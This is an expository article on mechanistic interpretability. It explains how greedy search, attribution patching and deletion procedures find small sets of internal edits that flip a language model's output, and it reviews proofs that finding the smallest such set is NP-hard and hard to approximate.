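# When greedy search finds the smallest set of internal interventions that changes a model's behavior

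## Internal interventions and greedy search

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns an input into an output. Researchers with access to the activations can change some of them partway through a run, let the rest of the computation continue, and observe the output. Such a change to one part of the network is called an internal intervention, or edit for short. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks arrive at their answers, rely heavily on these experiments and often look for the fewest edits that will change a model's answer to a different one. Trying every combination is impractical in all but the smallest models. Even GPT-2 small, which is tiny by present standards, has 144 attention heads and therefore about 481 million different sets of five. So researchers usually search greedily, adding or removing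 one edit at a time and choosing whichever looks best at that moment. The search is quick and often finds a set that works, but the result doesn't show whether a smaller set exists.

A small set makes a shorter explanation. A person can inspect five components one by one, but not fifteen hundred. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the preference for small sets as a common convention in the field. A small set also makes a more targeted edit because it leaves most of the model unchanged. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studies a classifier of people's professions trained on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. After a person inspected the internal features behind the classifier's decisions, the researchers switched off those irrelevant to predicting profession. On balanced data, accuracy on profession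 rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

### Units and kinds of edit

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Attention heads add information carried from some token positions to others. Blocks of neurons add the rest, where each neuron is a single number that has passed through a nonlinear function. An edit can target a head or a neuron at one position, something coarser, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, or something finer, such as the connection (edge) that carries one head's output into one later head.

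Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units of explanation. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

The directions $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the features, the coefficients $f_i$ are their strengths (most are zero on any one input), $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the error left over after the dictionary's reconstruction. Researchers edit a feature by changing its coefficient. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the vectors had dimensions, and kept the error term as one more editable unit because it accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

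The size of the smallest set depends heavily on which units are candidates for intervention. In the small model Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 feature and error units accounted for most of the performance at matching verbs to subjects, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because each error unit is an entire vector. Knocking out a few units from the feature circuit was enough to destroy the ability, compared with hundreds of neurons.

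Edits also differ in what they do to a unit. Ablation removes the unit's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset. Patching replaces it with the value from a run on another input. A standard pair of prompts is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the next word should be "Mary", and the same sentence with Mary giving the bag, where it should be "John". Copying one head's output from the second run into the first shows whether that head carries the difference. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish noising from denoising. Noising puts values from a corrupted prompt into a clean run and shows what the behavior depends on. Denoising puts values from a clean prompt into a corrupted run and shows what is enough to restore the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two are not symmetric.

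Steering adds an offset $\delta$ to a unit's current value. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, computed offsets from the average difference between prompts with ten worked examples and prompts with none. Adding tuned offsets to between 1 and 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of those in the attention heads, was typically enough to make a model perform a task without examples. For a single edit, adding the difference $a'-a$ has the same effect as overwriting $a$ with $a'$. For several edits, the results can differ. If one edited unit lies downstream of another, a patch still sets the later unit to $a'$, while an offset is added to a value that the earlier edit has already changed.

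### The effect function and the flip threshold

In its last step, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the model's top choice. The usual score for an edit is the difference between the logits of two answers. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this score most among the common ones because it is continuous, roughly linear in the residual stream, and unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally. Probability is a worse score because a component that adds 2 to an answer's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

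Write $s(S)$ for the logit of the new answer minus the logit of the original answer when all the edits in a set $S$ are in force. On the unedited model, $s(\emptyset)$ is negative. Then

$$f(S) = s(S) - s(\emptyset), \qquad \tau = -s(\emptyset).$$

The effect function $f(S)$ measures how far the edits in $S$ together move the score toward the new answer, with $f(\emptyset)=0$. The flip threshold $\tau$ is the original answer's lead, so the two answers tie when $f(S)=\tau$ and the new one is ahead when $f(S)>\tau$. We count a tie as a flip to keep the notation simple. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* reports a total logit difference of about 3 for GPT-2 small on the John and Mary sentences, so $\tau \approx 3$ there.

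Even when $f$ reaches $\tau$, a third token may have a higher logit than both answers, and an edit that merely damages the model also shrinks the gap between them, so it helps to check the individual logits as well. If $f$ is an average over many prompts, it can reach $\tau$ without every prompt flipping.

### Two search problems

A flip set is any $S$ with $f(S) \ge \tau$. The flip-set problem asks for the one with the fewest edits:

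$$\min |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(S) \ge \tau.$$

The fixed-budget problem sets the number of edits in advance and asks for the largest effect:

$$\max f(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |S| = k.$$

Solving the second problem exactly for every $k$ also solves the first, since the smallest $k$ whose best set reaches $\tau$ is the minimum. Approximate solutions to the second don't necessarily solve the first. If a search achieves 90% of the best possible effect at every budget, and the best set of five edits only just reaches $\tau$, the search's own set of five falls short, and the 90% figure alone doesn't determine how many more edits it needs.

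With few candidates, one can test every subset. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports the effect of all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons. In one test case, the smallest flip set had 4 neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 in Gemma-3-1B and 8 in Llama-3.2-1B. Among sets of the same size, the effect depended a good deal on which neurons were included.

Much of the literature is about finding a sufficient circuit, a set of components that reproduces the behavior when researchers ablate or patch everything outside it. This problem is slightly different because the interventions are on components outside the set, but the search methods are largely the same.

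### Attribution patching

Measuring one edit's effect takes one run of the model, so $N$ candidates take $N$ runs. Attribution patching replaces them with a single gradient calculation. To see how, let each edit turn on gradually. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, write $F(t)$ for the score when unit $i$ receives the shift $t_i\delta_i$ and the later layers respond, so that $t_i=0$ leaves the unit alone and $t_i=1$ applies the whole edit. With additive edits, $f(S)$ is then $F$ at the point where $t_i = 1$ for every $i$ in $S$ and 0 elsewhere, minus $F(0)$. A Taylor expansion around the unedited model gives

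$$f(S) = \sum_{i\in S} \nabla_{a_i}F\cdot\delta_i \;+\; \tfrac12\sum_{i,j\in S}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\delta_j \;+\; \dots$$

where $H_{ij}$ holds the second derivatives of the score with respect to units $i$ and $j$. Attribution patching keeps only the first sum. Each edit's estimate is the gradient at its activation times the change in that activation. The discarded terms with $i=j$ come from curvature along a single edit, and Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use their size relative to the estimate as a warning sign. The terms with $i \ne j$ are interactions between edits, and no list of single-edit scores contains them. Patches that overwrite values bring a further complication: the gradient at an early unit includes influence that travels through later units, and a patch on a later unit cuts that route. Nanda notes accordingly that attributions add up for heads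 in the same layer but not for a head in layer 7 and another in layer 8.

Attribution patching takes far less compute than patching each unit separately. Two forward passes supply the activations and their replacements, and one backward pass supplies the gradient at every unit. For GPT-2 XL, with 1,200 heads and a prompt of 100 tokens, patching each head and position separately takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four runs, a 30,000-fold difference by Nanda's estimate. Patching neurons separately would take even more runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron positions in Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

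The estimates can be very accurate for the largest single effects. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares them with full patching of every head in Llama-3.1-70B and finds a correlation of 0.983 and a 95% overlap between the two top-20 lists. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60, though, so the order further down the list is much less reliable. The estimates can also be less accurate on tasks built to test them. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found that the rank correlation between gradient scores and measured importance fell from 0.72 when models reversed sequences to 0.27 when they sorted them.

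Kramár and colleagues traced many misses to two causes. A unit may sit on a flat stretch of a nonlinear function, where the gradient is near zero although the full edit would have a large effect. Or its direct and indirect effects may nearly cancel, so that a small error in estimating either one is large relative to the total. Their improved version handles flat stretches in attention by recomputing the attention weights directly instead of relying on the gradient. To handle cancellation, it repeats the gradient calculation with one layer blocked at a time and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. These changes reduce the misses but don't eliminate them. In a separate step, the researchers measure the edits' actual effects, starting from the top of the ranked list. This identifies edits with inflated scores with little computation, but it doesn't find important edits ranked too low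 to be measured.

### Four greedy procedures

The procedures below all search for a flip set. They differ in whether they estimate or measure the effects of interventions, and in whether they add interventions to a set or remove them from a larger one.

```
ONE-SHOT RANKING
  g[i] = attribution of edit i on the unedited model, for every i
  sort the edits by g, largest first
  return the first k, for the smallest k with f(first k) ≥ τ

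ITERATIVE GREEDY ATTRIBUTION
  S = {}
  while f(S) < τ:
      g[i] = attribution of edit i with S in force, for every i not in S
      add the edit with the largest g to S
  return S

FORWARD SELECTION WITH MEASURED EFFECTS
  S = {}
  while f(S) < τ:
      gain[i] = f(S + i) − f(S), one model run for every i not in S
      add the edit with the largest gain to S
  return S

BACKWARD DELETION
  S = all candidate edits        (requires f(S) ≥ τ)
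  for each i, in some fixed order:
      if f(S − i) ≥ τ, remove i from S
  return S
```

The first three fail if they run out of edits before reaching $\tau$. For the fixed-budget problem, they stop at $k$ edits. Backward deletion repeatedly drops the edit whose removal reduces the effect least, until $k$ remain.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) finds circuits by one-shot ranking. It scores all edges, sorts them by absolute value, and keeps the top $k$. A flip-set search has to keep the sign, because an edit with a large effect in the wrong direction doesn't help. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) includes a baseline that takes one iterative step, recomputing gradient attributions after ablating a first group of heads. Forward selection needs $kN - k(k-1)/2$ runs to choose $k$ edits from $N$ candidates, or 710 runs to choose five of GPT-2 small's 144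 heads.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC, the best-known backward method. ACDC works from the output toward the input and permanently removes any edge whose removal changes the output distribution by less than a set tolerance. On a task in which GPT-2 small completes a span of years with a later date, ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

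Now take four edits whose effects simply add, with $\tau = 3.0$:

| Edit | Effect (logits) |
|---|---|
| A | 2.0 |
| B | 1.2 |
| C | 0.7 |
| D | 0.4 |

Assume also that each effect grows in proportion to the size of its edit, so that attribution is exact.

| Procedure | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot ranking | order A, B, C, D; A alone gives 2.0, A and B give 3.2 | {A, B} |
| Iterative greedy attribution | picks A; re-scores, finds the other scores unchanged, picks B | {A, B} |
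| Forward selection | four runs pick A, three more pick B | {A, B} |
| Backward deletion, order D, C, B, A | total falls from 4.3 to 3.9 to 3.2; B and A must stay | {A, B} |
| Backward deletion, order A, B, C, D | A must stay; B goes, leaving 3.1; C and D must stay | {A, C, D} |

When positive effects add, the first three methods always find the smallest set. No set of $k$ edits can beat the $k$ largest, so if the largest $k-1$ fall short of $\tau$, every other set of that size does too. Re-scoring and measuring are therefore unnecessary. Backward deletion gets the same answer if it tries removing the weakest edits first, but a bad order can leave it with an extra edit even in this easiest case. Conmy and colleagues found that the order of removal affected their results in one experiment.

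Trained networks rarely meet the conditions under which greedy search finds the smallest set. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes a search for the heads that carry a planned rhyme in Gemma-3-27B. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, but patching five together gave about three-quarters of the effect of overwriting the whole residual stream at the best layer. A method that starts by ranking heads by their individual effects would have had no basis for choosing the first one.

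### When a set is wrongly called minimal

A flip set of size $k$ proves that the minimum is at most $k$. Calling it the minimum also claims that no smaller set works, but a greedy search never tries nearly all of the smaller sets. Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically don't claim their circuits are minimal and test only that they are sufficient. Hadad and colleagues point out that a circuit can fail when any single component is removed yet still work when two are removed together, so removing components one at a time can give "a misleading sense of minimality".

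The set {A, C, D} passes an obvious test for being the smallest flip set, because removing any one of its edits stops it from flipping the model's answer. But some pair of edits also flips the answer, and B has the second-largest effect of the four edits. Someone who took {A, C, D} for the smallest flip set would wrongly conclude that no two edits can flip the answer and that B plays no part in the behavior.

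Even the smallest set of interventions may not be unique. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, editing all 12 neurons flipped the answer in 28 test cases, and 17 of these had at least two minimal flip sets with no neuron in common. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for sufficient circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They ran ACDC repeatedly on a copying task, varying how common the copied tokens were, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits differed in structure but were largely interchangeable. When several edges can do the same job, greedy pruning keeps some and drops others, and small differences in the input can change which ones it keeps. An edge's absence from the pruned circuit is therefore poor evidence that the model does not use that edge.

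## What counts as a minimal set, and how hard the smallest one is to find

In the example with four edits, {A, C, D} has no superfluous edit, yet {A, B} is smaller, so whether {A, C, D} is minimal depends on the definition. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality for sufficient circuits. Their definitions need only a yes-or-no test of whether a set works, so they also apply to flip sets, where the test is whether $f(S) \ge \tau$.

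### Four grades of minimality

A set that works is

- quasi-minimal if it has at least one member whose removal makes it fail,
- locally minimal if the removal of any single member makes it fail,
- subset-minimal if none of its proper subsets works, and
- cardinality-minimal, or simply the minimum, if no smaller set works anywhere among the candidates.

As long as the empty set doesn't work, each grade implies the ones listed before it.

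Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that takes two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and has six nodes. Its output is the XOR of the nodes (written $\oplus$), which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The nodes are

$$v_1 = x_2,\qquad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\qquad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\qquad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

Identical bits cancel under XOR, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the output is $x_2$. A circuit keeps some of the nodes and replaces the rest with 0. It works if its output equals $x_2$ on all four possible inputs.

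Sixteen of the 64 possible circuits work, and including $v_6$ never makes a difference. Eight of them contain $v_1$, both or neither of $v_2$ and $v_3$, and both or neither of $v_4$ and $v_5$. The other eight omit $v_1$ and contain exactly one vertex from each pair, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$.

| Grade | Working circuits that reach it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | all six nodes |
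| Locally minimal | 8 | {v1, v2, v3} |
| Subset-minimal | 5 | {v2, v4} |
| Cardinality-minimal | 1 | {v1} |

The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ is locally minimal. Without $v_1$ its output is always 0, and without $v_2$ or $v_3$ its output is $x_1 \oplus x_2$. But it is not subset-minimal, because removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which works alone. The pair $\{v_2, v_4\}$ is subset-minimal, because it stops working if either or both nodes are removed, even though it is twice the size of the minimum. The full network meets only the lowest grade of minimality, because $v_6$ is useless. Hadad and colleagues use $\{v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5\}$ as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but it is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five nodes changes the output.

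Flip sets in the same network behave the same way. On the input $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$, the nodes $v_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ equal 1, the others equal 0, and the output is 1. Ablating $v_1$ flips the output to 0. Ablating $v_4$ as well flips it back to 1, and ablating $v_5$ too flips it to 0 again. So $\{v_1, v_4, v_5\}$ is a flip set that stops working if any one edit is removed, even though each edit is enough by itself.

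### What deletion procedures guarantee

Hadad and colleagues analyze three deletion procedures that start from the full model. The procedures differ in how many tests they run and in what they guarantee when nothing is known about the test.

| Procedure | Tests for n components | Tests for 144 heads | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about log₂ n | 8 | returns a quasi-minimal set |
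| One deletion pass | n | 144 | goes through a quasi-minimal set |
| Repeated passes until nothing changes | up to n(n + 1)/2 | up to 10,440 | returns a locally minimal set |

For the 32,000 edges in the ACDC experiment, the corresponding numbers of tests are 15, 32,000 and up to about 512 million.

Binary search puts the components in a fixed order and considers the circuits left after removing the first $m$ of them. The full model ($m=0$) works and the empty circuit ($m=n$) fails, so at some point removing the next component must break a working circuit. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a circuit. It is quasi-minimal because removing that one component breaks it, but it may contain any number of useless components. In the XOR network, with the nodes in numerical order, the search runs two tests and returns all six nodes.

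A single deletion pass, the backward procedure from the previous section, tests each component once. It always reaches a quasi-minimal set at some point, but it may not end with one. This can happen with three edits whose effects add: a and b each contribute 1 logit toward the new answer, c subtracts 1 logit, and $\tau = 1$. All three just reach the threshold. A pass in the order a, b, c keeps a and b, because removing either one leaves a total of 0. It then removes c, which raises the total to 2. The result is {a, b}, although either edit alone would flip the answer. A second pass would remove one of them.

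Repeating the passes solves that problem but not the problem of pairs. On the XOR network, deletion in any order removes only $v_6$ and stops at the other five nodes, five times the minimum. The gap can be arbitrarily large. Hadad and colleagues construct a network whose input $x$ lies between 0 and 1. One node passes $x$ to the output. The others form $m$ pairs. Both nodes in a pair equal $x$, but one is added to the output and the other is subtracted, so the pairs cancel and the output is $x$. Removing any single node changes the output, so deletion stops immediately with all $2m+1$ nodes, even though one is enough.

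The three forward procedures from the previous section (one-shot ranking, iterative greedy attribution and forward selection) return quasi-minimal flip sets because they stop at the first set that reaches $\tau$. Removing the last edit leaves the previous set, which fell short of $\tau$. But some earlier edits may no longer be needed. Suppose edit P has an effect of 2.0 alone, and Q and R have 1.5 each. P together with either Q or R gives 2.5, Q and R together give 3.0, and all three also give 3.0. With $\tau = 3.0$, forward selection starts with P, the best single edit, and then has to add both Q and R. It returns {P, Q, R} although {Q, R} is enough. A deletion pass over the result would remove P. For a set of $k$ edits, the pass takes $k$ runs (three here), which is very few compared with the search.

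### When one pass is enough

Deletion does much better if the test is monotone, meaning that a working set still works when enlarged. Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass then always returns a subset-minimal set.

The proof is short. Suppose the pass returns $C$, but some proper subset $C'$ of $C$ also works. Pick a component $c$ that is in $C$ but not in $C'$. When the pass tested $c$, the set it held at that moment, $C_t$, still contained all of $C$, because deletion never puts anything back. Therefore

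$$C' \;\subseteq\; C \setminus \{c\} \;\subseteq\; C_t \setminus \{c\}.$$

Since $C'$ works and the test is monotone, $C_t \setminus \{c\}$ works too. The pass would then have removed $c$, which contradicts $c \in C$. So no proper subset of $C$ works.

Under a monotone test, locally minimal and subset-minimal sets are the same, and a second pass never removes anything. Finding a subset-minimal set takes $n$ tests, in any order. For flip sets, the test is monotone whenever the effect function $f$ is. It can also be monotone when $f$ isn't, as long as adding edits never takes $f$ from above the threshold to below it. The edits a, b and c violate this condition, since adding c to {a} lowers the total from 1 to 0. So one edit with a negative effect can remove the guarantee, even when all effects add.

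Without monotonicity, one can still show that a small set is subset-minimal by testing all its proper subsets. A set of five edits has only 30 non-empty proper subsets, but a set of 20 has more than a million.

Ordinary faithfulness tests need not be monotone. The XOR network is a counterexample, since {v1} works and {v1, v2} doesn't. Hadad and colleagues describe a stricter test that is monotone under certain conditions. It requires the circuit to stay close to the full model on every input in a region $Z$, whatever values the components outside the circuit receive, so long as inputs from a second region $Z'$ can produce those values. Writing $M(z)$ for the model's output and $M_C(z,\alpha)$ for the circuit's output when the components outside it have the values $\alpha$, the test is

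$$\lVert M_C(z,\alpha) - M(z)\rVert \le \delta \quad\text{for every } z \in Z \text{ and every } \alpha \text{ that inputs in } Z' \text{ can produce.}$$

Monotonicity holds if $Z'$ contains all of $Z$ and reachable values can be combined freely. The second condition means that if one input in $Z'$ gives some components certain values, and another input gives other components certain values, then a single input in $Z'$ produces both sets of values at once. Suppose a circuit passes the test and we add a component $c$, which was patched before and now computes its own values. The smaller circuit's test already included every value $c$ can compute as a patch, together with the same values in the other patched components. The larger circuit's test therefore adds no new cases, so the largest error can't increase.

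The second condition is demanding. For example, if a second-layer neuron always equals twice a first-layer neuron, one input may set the first-layer neuron to 1 and another may set the second-layer neuron to 6, but no single input does both. The more common test sets outside components to zero or to their averages and checks a sample of inputs, and it doesn't provide that guarantee.

### Minimal sets can be large, and there can be many

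Even with a monotone test, a subset-minimal set can be far from the smallest. Suppose one edit has an effect of 3.0 logits, a hundred others have 0.03 each, all effects add, and $\tau = 3.0$. The large edit alone flips the answer. The hundred small ones together reach exactly 3.0, and fall short if any one is missing. Both sets are subset-minimal, but one is a hundred times the size of the other. Deletion returns the set of a hundred edits if it tries removing the large edit first.

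The two sets share no edits, so finding one would give a researcher no hint of the other. The XOR network has five subset-minimal circuits: $\{v_1\}$, $\{v_2, v_4\}$, $\{v_2, v_5\}$, $\{v_3, v_4\}$ and $\{v_3, v_5\}$. No node is in all five. Four of them omit $v_1$, even though it looks essential because ablating it breaks the full network.

There may also be more than one minimum flip set. If each of GPT-2 small's heads contributed 1 logit and $\tau$ were 5, every set of five heads would be a minimum flip set. Real effects are less uniform, but small differences still leave many near-ties. Real models can also have disjoint minimal sets, as in the 12-neuron experiments described earlier. Finding a subset-minimal set therefore shows only that each of its members matters within that set.

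The two highest grades also take very different amounts of work to establish. Suppose a flip set in GPT-2 small has five heads. Checking whether it is subset-minimal takes at most thirty runs. Showing that it is the minimum means ruling out all of the roughly 17.7 million sets of up to four heads. Monotonicity reduces that number only slightly, to the 17.2 million sets of exactly four.

### The smallest flip set as a computational problem

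A cleverer algorithm might avoid testing all those sets. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, show that no algorithm can do so efficiently on every network, unless widely held conjectures in complexity theory are false. They study multi-layer perceptrons, the simplest standard kind of neural network. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the neurons in the layer before, adds a constant called its bias, and replaces a negative result with 0. The output is 0 or 1, so any change of output is a flip. Three of their problems are versions of the flip-set problem:

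- Circuit ablation: given an input, find at most $u$ neurons whose removal changes the output.
- Circuit clamping: given an input and a value $r$, find at most $u$ neurons such that fixing all of them at $r$ changes the output.
- Circuit patching: given an input $y$ and a set of other inputs, find at most $k$ neurons such that copying in their values from the run on $y$ gives every other input the same output as $y$.

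Editing the output neuron itself is off limits, since that would make the problems trivial.

All three problems are NP-complete. They belong to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, in this case by applying the edits and running the network. They are also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so an algorithm that always solved one of them in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the network's size) could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

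To prove such a result, researchers take a problem already known to be hard and build a network in which finding the smallest flip set would solve that problem. One construction by Adolfi and colleagues uses dominating sets. A graph is a collection of points (vertices) with some pairs joined by edges. A dominating set is a group of vertices such that every vertex in the graph is either in the group or joined by an edge to a member of it.

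1. For each vertex there is a neuron that always outputs 1.
2. For each vertex there is also an AND neuron, which reads the neurons of that vertex and its neighbors and outputs 1 only if all of them do.
3. A NOT neuron reverses each AND neuron's output.
4. The output neuron gives 1 only if all the NOT neurons do.

In the unedited network every AND neuron outputs 1, so every NOT neuron outputs 0 and the final output is 0. Ablating a vertex's neuron switches off the AND neurons for that vertex and its neighbors. The final output becomes 1 only when every AND neuron is off, which happens when the ablated vertices form a dominating set. Ablating an AND neuron directly is no better, because it switches off only that AND neuron, and ablating the corresponding vertex's neuron would switch it off too. The smallest flip set therefore has exactly as many neurons as the smallest dominating set has vertices.

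Suppose six vertices, numbered 1 to 6, form a row, with each joined to the next. Ablating neurons 2 and 5 flips the output, since vertex 2 covers the first three vertices and vertex 5 covers the last three. No single ablation flips it. Ablating 1, 3 and 5 also flips the output, and all three ablations are needed. A search that starts with all six ablations and removes 2, 4 and 6 first therefore ends with three edits instead of two. The smallest dominating set is easy to find in this example, but no known polynomial-time algorithm finds it for every graph.

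Any problem in NP, including the NP-complete ones, can be translated efficiently into the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Adolfi and colleagues suggest trying the good solvers that exist for satisfiability. The translation is available here because the problems concern given inputs. If one set of edits must change the output on every possible input, even checking a proposed set may take exponentially many runs, and the problem may no longer be in NP. For sufficient circuits, Adolfi and colleagues prove that requiring the circuit to match the model on all inputs puts the problem in a class believed to be strictly harder.

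### Small flip sets and shallow networks don't make it easy

Flip sets of practical interest are small, which might seem to remove the difficulty. Testing every set of $k$ neurons out of $n$ takes roughly $n^k$ runs, which for any fixed $k$ is a polynomial. But the exponent is $k$ itself. If $k=5$, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the number of runs by 32. One would prefer an algorithm whose running time has the form

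$$g(k)\cdot n^{c},$$

where $g$ can grow as fast as it likes but the exponent $c$ doesn't depend on $k$. A problem with such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable, with $k$ as the parameter. There can also be several parameters at once, such as the size of the set and the depth of the network.

Problems that are W[1]-hard or W[2]-hard are believed to have no such algorithm. The standard W[1]-hard problem is finding a clique of size $k$, a group of $k$ vertices that are all joined to one another, and the standard W[2]-hard problem is finding a dominating set of size $k$. Adolfi and colleagues prove that circuit ablation and clamping are W[1]-hard and that circuit patching is W[2]-hard. These results hold even when the parameters include the size of the flip set, the network's depth, its number of outputs, and its largest weight and bias, so keeping all of these small is not expected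 to make the search efficient.

Finding the smallest set of neurons to clamp is hard even with a single hidden layer. The construction has an input neuron for each vertex of a graph and a hidden neuron for each edge. Vertex neurons normally output 0, and an edge neuron becomes active only if the neurons at both its ends output 1. A clique of size $k$ has $k(k-1)/2$ edges, and the network outputs 1 if at least that many edge neurons are active. Clamping $k$ vertex neurons to 1 therefore flips the output only if those vertices form a clique. Clamping edge neurons doesn't help once $k$ is 4 or more, because it activates too few of them.

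Adolfi and colleagues find a useful tractable case. Circuit robustness is the reverse of circuit ablation. Given a group $H$ of neurons and a number $k$, the problem is to decide whether the output stays the same under every ablation of up to $k$ neurons from $H$. The general problem is as hard as ablation, but it is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the size of $H$. The algorithm tests all the relevant subsets of $H$, of which there are at most $2^{|H|}$, and a larger network only makes each run slower. For a shortlist of 20 neurons, that is about a million runs. If a greedy search finds a flip set of size $k$ within the shortlist, and no smaller set from the shortlist flips the output, $k$ is the minimum for the shortlist. A smaller flip set may still exist that uses neurons outside the shortlist.

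Knowing how many minimal circuits a network has would also help, because a heuristic search is more likely to find one if there are many. But counting the minimal sufficient circuits for a given input is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. A researcher who has found one minimal circuit therefore has no efficient general way to tell whether the network has two or millions.

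### What the results exclude about approximation

Adolfi and colleagues report that five kinds of approximation are also impossible for ablation, clamping and patching, again assuming standard conjectures. Three are probabilistic: algorithms that are right on all but a few inputs, algorithms that are right with high probability, and algorithms that are always right but only usually fast. The other two limit the size of the error, which might make them almost as useful as an algorithm that finds the minimum. One allows the answer to exceed the minimum by a fixed number of neurons. The other, a polynomial-time approximation scheme, gets within any chosen percentage of the minimum, with more computation for smaller percentages.

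The proofs for the three flip-set problems also rule out any constant-factor guarantee, which is a stronger result than the last two exclusions. If W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, then for any constant $c$, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a flip set at most $c$ times the minimum size. For ablation, this follows from the construction described above, because the smallest flip set and the smallest dominating set have the same size, and a constant-factor guarantee for dominating sets is already impossible under the same assumption. Ruling out constant factors also rules out fixed additive errors, since a set with at most $d$ extra members is at most $d+1$ times the minimum size.

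The proof for sufficient circuits is weaker. It rules out approximation ratios arbitrarily close to 1 but leaves open whether some fixed factor, such as 2, is achievable. Approximation results for one kind of problem therefore don't necessarily apply to the other, although researchers use much the same search methods on both.

None of these proofs rules out a guarantee that greedy search stays within some factor of the minimum, if that factor can grow with the network. For dominating sets, a simple greedy algorithm is guaranteed to stay within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of vertices. The same guarantee holds for the dominating-set network if the search edits only vertex neurons and uses a suitable score. The final output can't guide the search because it stays at 0 until the last AND neuron is off. The total input to the output neuron works much better because it rises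 by one each time another AND neuron turns off. With that score, forward selection on the row of six vertices might still start with vertex 3 and need three edits instead of two, but on larger graphs the number of edits stays within the logarithmic factor of the minimum.

Greedy search has no such guidance in the clique network, because clamping any single vertex neuron activates no edge neurons, so all the first choices look equally good. Both networks belong to families in which the smallest flip set is hard to find exactly. In the clique network, an edit contributes more when its neighbors are already in the set, whereas in the other network it contributes less when earlier edits have already covered its neighbors.

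### Does worst-case hardness matter for trained networks?

These results concern the hardest possible networks. A network whose weights encode a graph has little in common with one that has learned to predict text, and trained networks might have a structure that makes small flip sets easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues raise this objection themselves and mention redundancy as a possible example. If many circuits support the same behavior, a heuristic is more likely to find one of them, but the circuits then compete as explanations.

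They answer that little is known about which structures trained networks have, so it makes sense to begin by asking what is solvable without extra assumptions. They also point to experiments in which existing methods returned circuits that were unfaithful or larger than necessary, or that varied a great deal between tasks and settings, and conclude that the evidence so far is against a helpful structure. Finally, they argue that the results are relevant to transformers, which contain multi-layer perceptrons, at least when the search is over individual neurons.

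The first part is a good reason to study the worst case, but it doesn't show that trained networks resemble it. The second is weaker than it sounds, because a poor circuit shows only that one method failed on one network, and methods can fail on easy problems. For example, deletion in an unlucky order can miss the smallest set even when all effects add. To show that the problem is hard on trained networks, one would need evidence that good algorithms also fail, or that the computation needed for exact search grows steeply with network size.

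Adolfi and colleagues also suggest why ACDC often gives interesting results despite the hardness. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which share some useful properties of minimal circuits but may contain many superfluous parts. Whether this explanation is right depends on the test. If the test is monotone, one deletion pass gives a subset-minimal circuit, and any excess over the smallest circuit must come from which subset-minimal circuit the pass reaches. If the test isn't monotone, superfluous parts can survive the pass. Adolfi and colleagues list as an open problem whether there is always an efficient way to find a subset-minimal sufficient circuit when its size doesn't matter.

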